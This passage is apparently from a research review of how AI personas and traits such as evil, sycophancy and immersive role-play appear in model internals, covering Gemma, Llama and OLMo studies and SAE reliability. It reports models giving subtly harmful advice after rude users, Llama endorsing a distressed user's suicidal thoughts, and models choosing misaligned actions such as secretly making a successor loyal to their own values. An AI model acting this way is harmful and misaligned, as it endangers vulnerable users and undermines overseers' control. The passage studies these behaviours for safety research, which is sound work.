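| Being an AI (layer 9, #2575) | 95% | 74% | 77% | 99% | 47% | 21% |
| Comforting the user (layer 17, #143) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Being there to help (layer 17, #2439) | 85% | 8% | 29% | 69% | 14% | 0% |
| Being Gemma, made by Google (layer 22, #794) | 86% | 11% | 22% | 68% | 28% | 0% |

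Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role keeps a core of the Assistant's features and adds its own. Different roles keep different parts of that core. The feature for being there to help is active far more often in the robot's samples than in Jamy's, but the feature for asking whether it can help is active in 67% of Jamy's samples and only 24% of the robot's.

The team also counted a feature as present in a setting if its average strength there was at least half its highest average in any setting. By this measure, the Assistant shares 30, 44 and 24 features with the roles at the three layers, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the stories. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it shares 45, 27 and 34 with the roles and 0, 2 and 4 with the stories.

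### Do story characters really lack these features?

Part of this contrast comes from the design. Every message to the Assistant or a role comes from an emotional user, and many of the messages are identical in both settings except for the line that assigns the role. A request for a story has no upset user to comfort. The researchers note that the Assistant does not speak in a story, so it has no need to express its traits.

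The entropy filter also makes this result more likely. Suppose a feature is active in every sample from the Assistant and the four roles. If it is also active in 10% of the stories, $H$ is about 0.93 and the filter keeps it, but at 20% $H$ rises to about 0.955 and the filter removes it. An Assistant feature common to all four roles therefore entered the study only if it was rare in stories. Steering offers some separate support, since strengthening most of the trait features changed the roles but not the story characters, although habits like asking the user for questions would rarely fit in a story anyway.

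*Story Imprinting* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people. In 100 of them, a helpful character began giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The fine-tuned Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

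The Assistant also learns more from characters who resemble it. In some of the stories, helpful characters start talking about bees when someone tells them not to do something, while dismissive characters talk about crows. After training on both, the Assistant mostly talked about bees. When prompted to adopt a dismissive persona, the model learned more from the dismissive characters.

This would be surprising if the Assistant had nothing in common with people in stories. The two studies used different models, so they don't directly contradict each other. Both findings could hold if the Assistant shares general features with helpful people everywhere, perhaps for politeness or giving advice, and the entropy filter removed these features because they are active in all three settings.

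### Poppy the dog

The features that make up Poppy, a dog, change from layer to layer. At layer 9, Poppy has only two sizable tone or concept features, "dog" and "childlike", and 98% of the "dog" feature's activity is on Poppy. At layer 17, Poppy has 19, including "dog" again, "young child", "hugs", "childlike" and "gentle". At layer 22, the labels are narrower, such as "fidgeting", "cuteness" and "pleading".

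Poppy also keeps parts of the Assistant. When a user reported getting an airline to pay for a broken luggage handle, the Assistant called it fantastic news and praised the user for standing their ground. Poppy barked, called it the best news ever and praised the user for talking to the airline. Both replies have much the same message, which is consistent with the comforting feature being active in both.

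The other roles change in a similar way across layers. The robot begins with a "technology" feature and ends with features for heavy machinery and a calculating tone. Jamy has no tone or concept feature at layer 9 but has features for a gritty, Southern tone by layer 17. All five speakers, including the Assistant, share 24 features at layer 9, 20 at layer 17 and 9 at layer 22. This decline agrees with Murugan, who found that persona-specific features were concentrated in late layers.

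Jane is closest to the Assistant in style. At layer 22, the two share about twice as many tone and concept features as they would if their features were independent, while the robot and the Assistant share only about a third as many as expected. But the robot shares the most of the Assistant's identity. A single axis could not show that the Assistant resembles a teacher in manner and a machine in how it describes itself.

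The most useful evidence for the idea that characters consist of smaller parts is that the parts also work in other characters. Nearly all the tone features had a consistent effect on the Assistant too. When a childlike feature was strengthened, Gemma introduced itself as "a really big helper, like a super smart robot". The number of parts is weaker evidence, because two of Poppy's features at layer 17 have the label "childlike" and could be variants of one feature that the SAE has split. The team also did not strengthen "dog", "childlike" and "gentle" together in the default Assistant to see whether something like Poppy would appear.

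### Switching on immersive role-play

Some narrative features make the prose richer, but when Danilov and colleagues weakened them, the Assistant's style or commentary also returned. Two such features at layer 9 distinguish the Assistant from the other settings especially well, and Llama has a similar one at layer 15. The table shows the share of samples in which each was active.

| Feature | Assistant | Roles | Stories on request | Continuing a given story |
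|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma #4360 | 8% | 91–100% | 100% | 21% |
| Gemma #133 | 4% | 45% for Jane, 98–100% for the others | 100% | 100% |
| Llama #101460 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 86% |

The team calls the state these features help to produce *Immersive Simulation Mode*. Feature #4360 activates on very few tokens, mainly just before the output begins, and seems to start a requested performance. Feature #133 stays active through long stretches of a character's speech and has the stronger effect. Lyra, an archivist character, normally adjusts her spectacles and speaks of old parchment, but when #133 is weakened she says, "Okay, hello! I'm Lyra, and I'm the archivist here." Strengthening #133 makes the default Assistant call itself a complex network of code and start describing sunlight and ripples.

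The researchers also checked this using an axis between the Assistant and the roles, like that of Lu and colleagues. They steered each of the eleven narrative features whose weakening brought the Assistant back, measured how far later activations moved along the axis, and subtracted the shift expected from the feature's direction alone. Strengthening each of the eleven moved the activations towards the roles by more than random features did.

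None of the features they kept imposes only the Assistant's manner of speaking, and they suggest this manner is what remains when immersive mode is off. However, OpenAI found a feature for the Assistant's instructional tone in GPT-4o. This may therefore not be true of every model, or the filters may have excluded a similar Gemma feature.

### Emotional users

A model can also drift from the Assistant's manner without being asked to play a role. Lu and colleagues had other models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Conversations about coding or writing kept the models near the Assistant's end of the axis, but therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness moved them away. In one of the worst cases, Llama endorsed a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. With capping, it recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

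The user's latest message predicted where the next reply fell on the axis well ($R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.77), but predicted the change from the previous reply poorly (0.10). As with the emotion vectors in Claude, the model's state seems to follow the current text more than it builds up from turn to turn.

Immersive features may be part of the mechanism. In Gemma, feature #133 was sometimes active in the default setting, most often when users expressed stress (23%) or anger (16%). Playful users could also trigger it. One addressed Gemma as a "wise digital oracle" and asked it to settle an argument about a shared drive, and Gemma began its reply by describing itself adjusting its "digital spectacles". When the feature was weakened, Gemma gave an ordinary offer of help instead.

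The researchers tested how this develops in a pilot with 12 emotional prompts and 12 neutral ones, each continued for ten turns by a model playing the user. On the emotional prompts, feature #133 in Gemma was strong from the first reply and averaged 72% of the level it usually has in the roles. In Llama, feature #101460 began at zero and reached its level in the roles by the fourth turn. Both features stayed almost inactive on the neutral prompts. In three of the emotional conversations, Llama nevertheless repeated safety refusals, which suggests that other mechanisms can override the immersive mode.

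The pilot is weak evidence that Gemma and Llama behave differently. The team chose the 12 emotional prompts from those that had already activated the feature in Gemma, so Gemma was almost certain to respond immediately. The simulated user also had instructions to deepen the immersion and, if the opening message treated the AI as having a body or feelings, to keep doing so. Llama may therefore have been following the user into a role-play and reacting little to emotion.

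Danilov and colleagues speculate that immersive mode amplifies the emotional instability others have seen in Gemma. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) describes Gemma-3-27B expressing more and more distress, in fluent sentences, as it repeatedly fails at a task. Nobody has yet shown that the immersive features cause this.

### How selective the steering test was

Random directions often pass the steering test, so passing it reveals little about a feature. Danilov and colleagues tested 50 random directions per layer, and 72%, 60% and 40% of them passed at the three layers. Most of those that passed had no consistent effect across settings, and almost none made the writing more literary, so the narrative class looks real. None brought out the Assistant either, but that is weaker evidence than it seems. Assistant-inducing features are so rare that, at the same rates, only three or four would be expected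 among the 86 random directions that passed.

The judge's instructions may also make the features look more coherent than they are. The instructions stated that a feature "does ONE coherent thing" and asked the judge to find that effect across all the outputs. On a sample of 191 outputs, the judge and a person agreed 92% of the time on whether the effect was present. But that person had read the judge's description first, so the comparison doesn't test whether someone who hadn't read it would have described the feature the same way.

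The team steered with features instead of removing them because, in a preliminary check, removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour associated with it. They think this is because several features carry the same information at several tokens. If they are right, features like #143 can produce the Assistant's habits without being necessary for them.

The models are also small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and four roles in 50-token replies are a narrow sample of those a model can play. In a student project on Gemma 3 27B, Demir found that assistant-like and theatrical roles again lie at opposite ends of the main direction of variation, this time in SAE feature strengths. This is evidence for the Assistant Axis in a larger model, but not for the more detailed claims about which features the roles share.

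## OLMo-3 and other open training runs: when trait representations form

The models discussed so far have at most two versions, one from before post-training and one from after. Comparing the two can show that a direction predates the Assistant, but not when it formed. To find that out, researchers need *checkpoints*, copies of a model's weights that some developers save during pretraining and publish. The Allen Institute for AI has published checkpoints for its open model OLMo-3-7B, saved about every 4 billion tokens.

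In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tried to extract trait vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 of these checkpoints. The first checkpoint was saved after 4.2 billion tokens and the last after 6.1 trillion.

### A character called Alex

The usual method for computing a trait vector starts by telling an assistant how to behave, but a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions. Because a base model does continue documents, Moskvoretskii and colleagues described a character called Alex, who wants other people to suffer in one version and wants to help them in the other. After the description, they added the start of a sentence, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside", and let the model write up to 64 more tokens. Each trait had five pairs of descriptions and 20 situations.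 GPT-4.1 mini scored the continuations, and the team computed each vector in the usual way from those that were coherent and showed the intended behaviour.

To test a vector, the team used it to steer the same checkpoint in 20 new situations that did not describe Alex's character. The first vectors that worked came from about 0.22% of the way through pretraining, after some 13 billion tokens, or roughly 10 billion words.

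At 21 billion tokens, the model normally continued the prompt "If Alex had to deal with competitors in business" by writing that he would produce a lot of things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote that "the only way to get rid of them is to kill them".

Random directions of the same length did not have this effect, nor did vectors the team computed from the same continuations after shuffling the evil and kind labels. Across the checkpoints they compared, the real vectors changed the trait scores three to ten times as much as these controls.

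The effects are modest on average, though. At the end of pretraining, the evil vector raised the average evil score by 11 points on a 100-point scale, from a baseline of about 1.5. The scores varied widely, so the vector probably raised the score a lot for some continuations and little or not at all for many others. The steering was also strong. For three of the four traits, the added vector was half as long as a typical activation, the strength at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 no longer described fraud accurately. OLMo's continuations averaged only 59 out of 100 for coherence in this test.

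The four traits appeared at different times. The evil vector reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, almost as soon as the team could extract it. Sycophancy and impoliteness were also fairly easy to steer at 21 billion. Humour was only starting to respond by then, and its effect was still small at the end of pretraining. In one example, the steered model's account of how a refrigerator works became a mildly silly argument about whether to call it a freezer or an icebox. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that evil is simple and common online, while humour requires a sensitivity to context that the model develops slowly. This is plausible, but they did not measure how often each trait appears in OLMo's training text.

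Emotions also differ in when they become steerable during training. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) reports that vectors for anger and fear could steer a model at earlier checkpoints than vectors for surprise, disgust and sadness. The vectors for those three emotions also had weaker effects. Shu and colleagues found that in finished models, disgust was spread over many weak features, while fear depended on a few strong ones. An emotion that relies on a few features may be easier to capture in a single vector, so part of the difference in timing may come from this method of steering.

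### Why the date is an upper bound

The team could not extract vectors from the earliest checkpoints because the model's writing was incoherent or did not show the trait. The model may have represented the trait before it could express it in writing, so the 0.22% figure is the latest point at which the first trait directions could have formed.

Two other studies support reading it this way. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that the method used on Claude's emotions fails in small base models. It attributes this to the models' inability to reliably follow a request to write a sad story, not to a lack of emotion representations. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, measured a similar delay directly, though for grammar and not for traits. They gave checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, phrases like "The keys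 to the cabinet" and tested whether a linear classifier could tell from the model's final activations that the subject is plural, and whether the model itself preferred "are" to "is". In Pythia-6.9B, the classifier was almost always right by step 512, about 0.4% of the way through training, when the model's own choices were still at chance.

He and colleagues trace the delay to the *readout*, the weights that convert the last activation into a score for each token. These weights also have to be learned. In small models they trained from scratch, raising only the readout's learning rate made the gap close sooner. The point in training at which a trait appears in a model's writing therefore depends partly on how quickly the readout is learned.

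Researchers could get around this by running finished stories about cruel and kind people through the early checkpoints, rather than having the checkpoints write, and looking for a difference in the activations. Lu and colleagues did something similar when they gave a base model the answers of its post-trained version. The proposed test would show when the model begins to distinguish such characters, but not when the distinction begins to affect its writing.

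### How much of the early direction survives

The evil vector from the earliest usable checkpoint has a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the one from the end of pretraining, and the other traits have roughly the same figure. Similarity to the final vector rises throughout pretraining, fastest near the start.

In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions have a similarity close to zero, so 0.3 is far from chance. It is still an angle of about 73°. If $u$ is the early vector and $v$ the final one, both scaled to length one, then

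$$u = 0.3\,v + 0.95\,w ,$$

where $w$ is perpendicular to $v$. Steering with $u$ at a strength of 0.5 pushes the activation by only 0.15 along the final direction and by nearly 0.48 along something else. Either the small push is enough, or $w$ also carries some of the trait. The team did not separate these possibilities, which they could do by steering with $w$ alone.

Another of their experiments makes the second possibility more likely. They extracted three evil vectors from the final checkpoint, one each from descriptions of Alex, dialogue in which he speaks, and short stories. The similarity between any two of these vectors is below 0.5, yet each vector generally raised the evil score on the other two kinds of text. "Evil" in OLMo therefore seems to correspond to several related directions, and a trait vector is an average that depends on the examples used to extract it.

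Trait vectors may also overlap partly because a model's activations tend to vary much more along some directions than others, which makes even unrelated vectors look alike. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this in Qwen by rescaling the activations to vary equally in every direction. The similarity between the misalignment directions from bad financial advice and from reckless sports advice then fell from 0.57 to 0.04. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report no such correction, so the effects of the early and late vectors are better evidence of continuity than the angle between them.

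The kind of evil expressed also changed. A language model sorted the evil continuations into the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four categories: harm as a means to an end, harm in response to a wounded ego, harm for an ideal, and harm for pleasure. Harm for pleasure became more common early in pretraining, while harm from a wounded ego and harm for an ideal stayed rare throughout. The prompts may partly explain this pattern, since their descriptions of Alex mention his satisfaction in other people's pain.

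### Steering the finished assistant

The most important test of the origin claim was whether vectors from pretraining could steer OLMo's final post-trained version. Vectors from every stage of pretraining, including the first 100 billion tokens, shifted its behaviour, though later ones generally worked better. If post-training had replaced the model's representation of evil with a new one, these vectors should have had no effect.

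The Allen Institute also publishes the model after each stage of post-training, so the team could see when the model became more resistant to the vectors. Supervised fine-tuning weakened the effect of the impoliteness vector, as expected from training on thousands of polite answers. The effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors weakened only after training on preferences between answers. The final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, made little further difference.

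The evil vector had a larger effect after supervised fine-tuning than in the base model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues think this is because vectors are easier to extract from a model that follows instructions. That might explain an increase when they extract a new vector at each stage, but not when they steer with a fixed vector from pretraining. They also readjusted the steering strength for the post-trained models and switched to a chat format, and either change could affect the comparison. Differences between post-training stages are easier to interpret than the difference between the base model and the first post-training stage.

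The team repeated the study on Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model with different training data. Trait vectors already worked at its earliest published checkpoint, which comes after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining. This shows that the general pattern is not peculiar to OLMo, though the checkpoint is too late to confirm the 0.22% figure. Vectors from pretraining also steered the post-trained Apertus, with one exception. Evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens, a point late in pretraining, had almost no effect on the post-trained model. The team used a steering strength of 0.3 for evil in that test, compared with 0.5 for sycophancy and 0.7 for impoliteness, which may partly explain the weak effect.

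Apertus rarely produced text that the judge accepted as humorous, but its humour vector steered better than OLMo's. How often a model shows a trait when asked is therefore a poor predictor of how well that trait's vector steers, and the same was true of the OLMo checkpoints.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses it. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they studied four traits, three of which developers try to remove, and because a direction can keep its meaning while post-training adds new mechanisms around it.

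### Crosscoders through time

Trait vectors require a list of traits. To see which features a model forms without one, researchers could train an SAE at every checkpoint, but each dictionary would number and divide its features differently. The crosscoder described in the GPT-4o case avoids this, because it extends from two models to any number of checkpoints:

$$f_i(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{t} e_i^{t}\cdot x^{t}+a_i\Big),\qquad \hat{x}^{\,t}=\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^{\,t}+b^{t}.$$

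Here $x^{t}$ is the activation at checkpoint $t$ for the same token of the same text, and $\sigma$ sets weak or negative values to zero. Each feature has a single strength $f_i(x)$ but a separate direction $d_i^{\,t}$ for every checkpoint. The sparsity penalty increases with the length of these directions, so a direction shrinks towards zero at checkpoints where the feature does not help reconstruct the activation. The length $\lVert d_i^{\,t}\rVert$ over time shows when the feature appears, and the angle between $d_i^{\,t}$ and $d_i^{\,s}$ shows how far its direction has turned between checkpoints $s$ and $t$.

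*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tracked features across 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features were present in the random weights before training and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000 and usually lasted once formed. Before then, the models mainly learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow each other.

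Feature directions also changed abruptly at about the same time. A feature's direction before step 1,000 was almost perpendicular to its direction afterwards, but from then on it turned slowly and stayed clearly similar to its final direction. The trait vectors in OLMo changed in a similar way. The timing is hard to compare, because Pythia's step 1,000 came after a larger fraction of training (0.7%) than the change in OLMo, but after less text (about 2 billion tokens).

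More complex features tended to peak later. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 random features on a scale from a single word to a rich theme that unites different contexts, and the ratings correlated with peak time at 0.31. If this holds for traits, one would expect a feature for insults to peak before one for irony.

Ge and colleagues also looked at which features the model used to choose the verb in sentences like "The teachers near the desk are". A few dozen features accounted for most of its success, but different features dominated at different points in training, even while the behaviour stayed the same. A trait vector might not reveal such a change, because it could keep working while the features that produce the trait are replaced.

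Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, designed a measure for this kind of turnover. A long direction shows that a feature is present, but not that the model relies on it. For each feature, they estimated how much worse the model would be at choosing the right verb without it, which they call the indirect effect, or $\mathrm{IE}$. They then computed each checkpoint's share of the total:

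$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^{\,t}=\frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{\,t}|}{\sum_s |\mathrm{IE}_i^{\,s}|}.$$

In Pythia-1B, a feature for plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers", has a share of 2% after 1 billion tokens, 68% after 4 billion and 30% after 286 billion. Early on, the model relied more on features for word fragments, such as "-ans" in "vans". BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, began with separate features in each language for some grammatical roles and later formed features shared across languages. One feature responds to the idea of a boss in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi.

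The boss feature is about as close as these studies come to psychology. Bayazit and colleagues studied grammar, and Ge and colleagues report no features for traits or emotions. Nobody appears to have used a crosscoder to follow features for traits, emotions or character types through pretraining. Part of the problem is that models with 160 million or 1 billion parameters may represent little about character. Bayazit and colleagues also warn that comparing many checkpoints takes a lot of compute in models beyond 7 billion parameters. OLMo-3-7B is roughly at that limit, and its checkpoints are public.

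Another method, which takes less compute, is to train an ordinary SAE on the final checkpoint and apply it to earlier ones. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) did this with Pythia-12B on academic exam questions. Under 3% of the tracked features were active in the first 1,000 steps, compared with over 99% at the end. The share fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points in the next 10,000. The paper suggests that the fall may reflect a reorganisation of the features. Since feature directions change during training, an SAE from the last checkpoint may also miss a feature that already exists but points in a different direction. The method therefore shows when features reach something like their final form, which may be long after they first appear.

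When a feature forms also depends on the model and on the criterion for counting it as formed. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) used published checkpoints from seven models to test when a small set of internal directions becomes enough to preserve a given behaviour. The number of directions needed depended on the behaviour, and the pattern over training differed between models.

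### From the base model to the assistant

For most models, researchers can compare only the base model and the assistant. In 2024, Kissane and others trained SAEs on base models, applied them to the chat versions and found that they usually still reconstructed the activations well. OpenAI later relied on this when it used a base-model SAE to find the persona features in GPT-4o. Good reconstruction shows that most of what the chat model represents can be expressed in the base model's SAE features. It is weaker evidence about the Assistant's personality, which might depend on a few new directions that add little to the total reconstruction error.

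Drake and Eberstadt's transplant of a misalignment direction, described earlier, is more directly relevant to personality. They worked with Qwen models that shared only pretraining, moving the direction from a fine-tuned assistant into the untouched base model and from a fine-tuned base model into an assistant trained on secure code. The effect was small, with about 2.8% misaligned answers, but another meaningful direction, for sentiment, produced only 0.4%.

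One possible weakness is that the pair estimated the direction from answers to the same eight questions they used to test it. On 20 new questions, the base model gave misaligned answers 6.3% of the time with the transplanted direction, 3.4% with a random direction and 3.8% with no steering. They built a second misalignment vector from ordinary contrasting prompts, without data from misaligned models, and it worked in all three models they tried, including the base model.

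The base model's activations also differed between misaligned and aligned answers. A classifier trained on them ranked a misaligned answer above an aligned one about 89% of the time, while classifiers trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance. Together with the steering results, this suggests that the base model represents misaligned behaviour and can produce it when steered.

Drake and Eberstadt conclude only that the direction predates post-training. They do not attribute it to human writing, because recent pretraining data may include text written by aligned assistants. The same caution applies to OLMo and to the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which already described itself as an Anthropic model.

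### What post-training adds

The same study also found that a direction that works in a base model may not work in the assistant made from it, which fits less well with simple inheritance. The transplanted direction worked in the base model and in the assistant trained on secure code. In the original assistant, before any of the researchers' fine-tuning, it produced no misaligned answers in 800, at a strength where the second vector made 11.5% of answers misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the transplanted direction includes components specific to the fine-tuned model it came from, which do not represent misalignment in the original assistant, but they have not tested this.

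Researchers can train a crosscoder on a base model and its chat version to look for entirely new features, but the sparsity penalty can make an existing feature look new. If a feature contributes a vector of length $s$ to a model's activation whenever it is active, training the crosscoder gives it the length $a$ that minimises $(s-a)^2+\lambda a$, which is $a=s-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=2$, a feature of length 5 in the chat model gets a length of 4, while the same feature at length 1 in the base model gets a length of 0. The feature then looks new, although post-training only made it five times stronger.

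*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* found that errors of this kind were common in a comparison of a small Gemma model before and after chat training. Minder and others removed most of them by replacing the sparsity penalty with a limit on the number of active features. Some features were still found only in the chat model, and these respond to false information, personal questions to the model, and several reasons for refusing a request.

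How the Assistant answers questions about itself and what it refuses to do make up a good part of what users would call its character. Predicting web text rarely requires features for these behaviors, because people seldom write as a machine that strangers question and try to misuse. The origin claim therefore looks stronger for traits the Assistant shares with people, such as cruelty or flattery, than for habits specific to its role.

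### Changing the pretraining data

Neither these findings nor the earlier search for web pages that activate a feature shows which text is responsible. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this by changing the training data. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only what the text said about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers replaced the 9% of the pretraining data that was about AI or sinister nonhuman minds like HAL 9000. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

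The team then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one scenario, the assistant could make a successor model secretly loyal to the assistant's values. One set of scenarios came from articles about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered similar situations. A second set came from textbooks, and no documents were written for it.

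| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories and reports of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories and reports of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model with no preference would choose the misaligned action half the time. The scores of 45% and 51% are both close to that, so the documents about badly behaved AI may have done little more than leave the model undecided. The documents about well-behaved AI had a much clearer effect, which also appeared on the textbook questions, so it can't come only from memorising the right answers. However, the two sets of questions are similar in style and subject.

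The effect persisted after supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that exposing a model to more bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train out.

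Timing mattered less than the early formation of trait vectors in OLMo would suggest. In one version, the team added the good examples only in the last 1% of the base model's training. After post-training, this model made 15.2% misaligned choices, compared with 13.2% for the model that had read such examples throughout. These results weigh against Moskvoretskii and colleagues' argument that developers should intervene in the earliest part of pretraining, when trait directions form. A model may learn early what cruelty or deceit is, while data added much later can still change whether it expects an AI assistant to be cruel or deceitful.

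This experiment gives the best causal evidence that pretraining text affects the Assistant's conduct, but the evidence is limited to multiple-choice answers from small models, with one training run for each main condition. The experiment also concerns writing about AI, and its filter left human villains in the data, so the results don't show what a model would be like if it had never read about cruel people.

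The researchers did not study the models' internals. They released the models partly so that others could compare features and try steering, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison for traits. If pretraining supplies the concepts and later text mainly links them to the Assistant, a vector for deceit should be much the same in all four models and differ mostly in how active it is when the model writes as an AI.

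## Tests of whether sparse autoencoders find units the model uses

An SAE produces a dictionary of directions from any activations researchers give it. If the dictionary has a direction for cruelty, the model may compute with that direction, or the direction may just be a convenient way for the SAE to compress the activations. If the model uses the direction, it should reappear when researchers retrain the SAE, and an SAE trained on activations from an untrained network should not produce an equally convincing dictionary.

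### Retraining with another seed

An SAE's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seed and matched features between them. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46°) with those of the same feature in the other SAE. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. In the much smaller Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each shared 42%. Even across nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

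Many of the unshared features are easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the feature matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A single training run therefore misses some interpretable features. Larger dictionaries also overlapped less, and SAEs that keep the $k$ largest values overlapped less than those with a sparsity penalty. The SAE for GPT-4o's persona features has 2.1 million features and limits how many can be active, so many of its features would probably change with another seed.

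This doesn't mean that the toxic persona feature would be among them. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied which features recur, by training 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2. For every feature $i$ in one SAE, with direction $d_i$, they computed the share of the other $N=95$ SAEs that contain a similar direction:

$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i,\,d_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

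The average was about 0.75, and most features recurred in either nearly all the SAEs or almost none. The stable features affected the model's predictions much more. Removing them worsened the predictions more even when the team removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity.

The written explanations of stable and unstable features also differ. The word "substring" appears in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. Features for flattery or villainy concern meaning more than spelling, so they seem closer to the stable ones. But the studies of personality features described so far do not appear to have retrained their SAEs to check whether these features are stable.

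A feature can also fail to recur although the information it carries does. Suppose that one SAE describes a three-dimensional region of the activations with the directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another uses

$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2),\qquad \tfrac13(2,-1,2).$$

Both sets span the same region, but no direction in one has a similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so the test finds no matches. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2, where individual unstable features rarely recur but the region they span together largely does. If the features for an Assistant trait behave like this, the region is a property of the model, while the number of features in it and their labels depend partly on chance during training.

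### What sparsity merges and hides

Even a perfectly reproducible feature could mislead, because sparsity can merge two concepts into one, as in the background section's example of hostility and humour becoming a single "sarcasm" feature. Training with different seeds might produce the same merged feature every time, so retraining would not reveal the problem. Nor is a feature necessarily a smallest unit. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work in which a second SAE, a "meta SAE", broke the features of an ordinary SAE into more specific parts.

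The same example showed absorption, where a specific feature keeps a more general one from activating. Researchers have studied this mostly with spelling. An SAE's feature for words that start with L may stay off on "lion" if the SAE also has a feature for "lion" itself.

Absorption makes it risky to infer that a trait is absent because its feature is inactive. For example, a monitor based on a hostility feature could miss hostile sarcasm. Absorption also weakens part of the comparison between Gemma's Assistant and its story characters. The feature for comforting the user was absent from the stories, but a kind character might activate a narrower feature for comfort between friends. One check would be to run a trait vector for comfort over the same stories and read the passages where the vector is strongly active but the feature for comforting the user is not.

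### Concepts that form curves

SAEs rest on the assumption that each concept has its own direction, which doesn't suit concepts that vary continuously. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama-3.1-8B's activations for days, ages, temperatures and colours lie along smooth, often curved shapes, which they call manifolds. When they moved the activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers also changed smoothly.

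An SAE can describe such a shape with a few features that are all active everywhere on it, or it can *tile* the shape with many features that each cover a short stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs mix the two untidily. They argue that this helps explain why features change with the seed, since there are many equally good ways to tile a curve. It would also explain why steering with one feature is often brittle, because the feature's direction is right for only one stretch of the curve and pushing far along it takes the activation off the curve.

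Tiling could also crowd out rare traits. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat an SAE as having $N$ entries to divide among concepts so as to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i),\qquad \sum_i n_i=N,$$

where $p_i$ is how often concept $i$ occurs, $n_i$ is its number of entries, and $L_i$ is the loss that remains. Suppose that a curved concept occurs on 10% of tokens and its loss falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Its hundredth entry then lowers the average loss by about 0.00005. A simple concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would lower it by at most 0.00001 with its first entry, so the SAE does better to add another tile. In one simulation with a single curved concept, an SAE with 100 million entries found only 3 million concepts.

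Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs are in this situation. When they trained small SAEs on shapes where the concept varied in strength as well as position, the SAEs did not keep adding tiles. Emotions also vary in strength, so SAEs may avoid the problem with them. But the circular arrangement of emotions by valence and arousal is the sort of shape an SAE might cut into arbitrary pieces. The exact boundary between a "gloomy" feature and a "brooding" one could therefore be arbitrary, and needs to be checked for this before anyone reads much into it.

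### Massive activations

Researchers often rank features by how much removing each one worsens the model's predictions. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the top-ranked features in GPT-2 were less reproducible than features chosen at random. An average of 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a second SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

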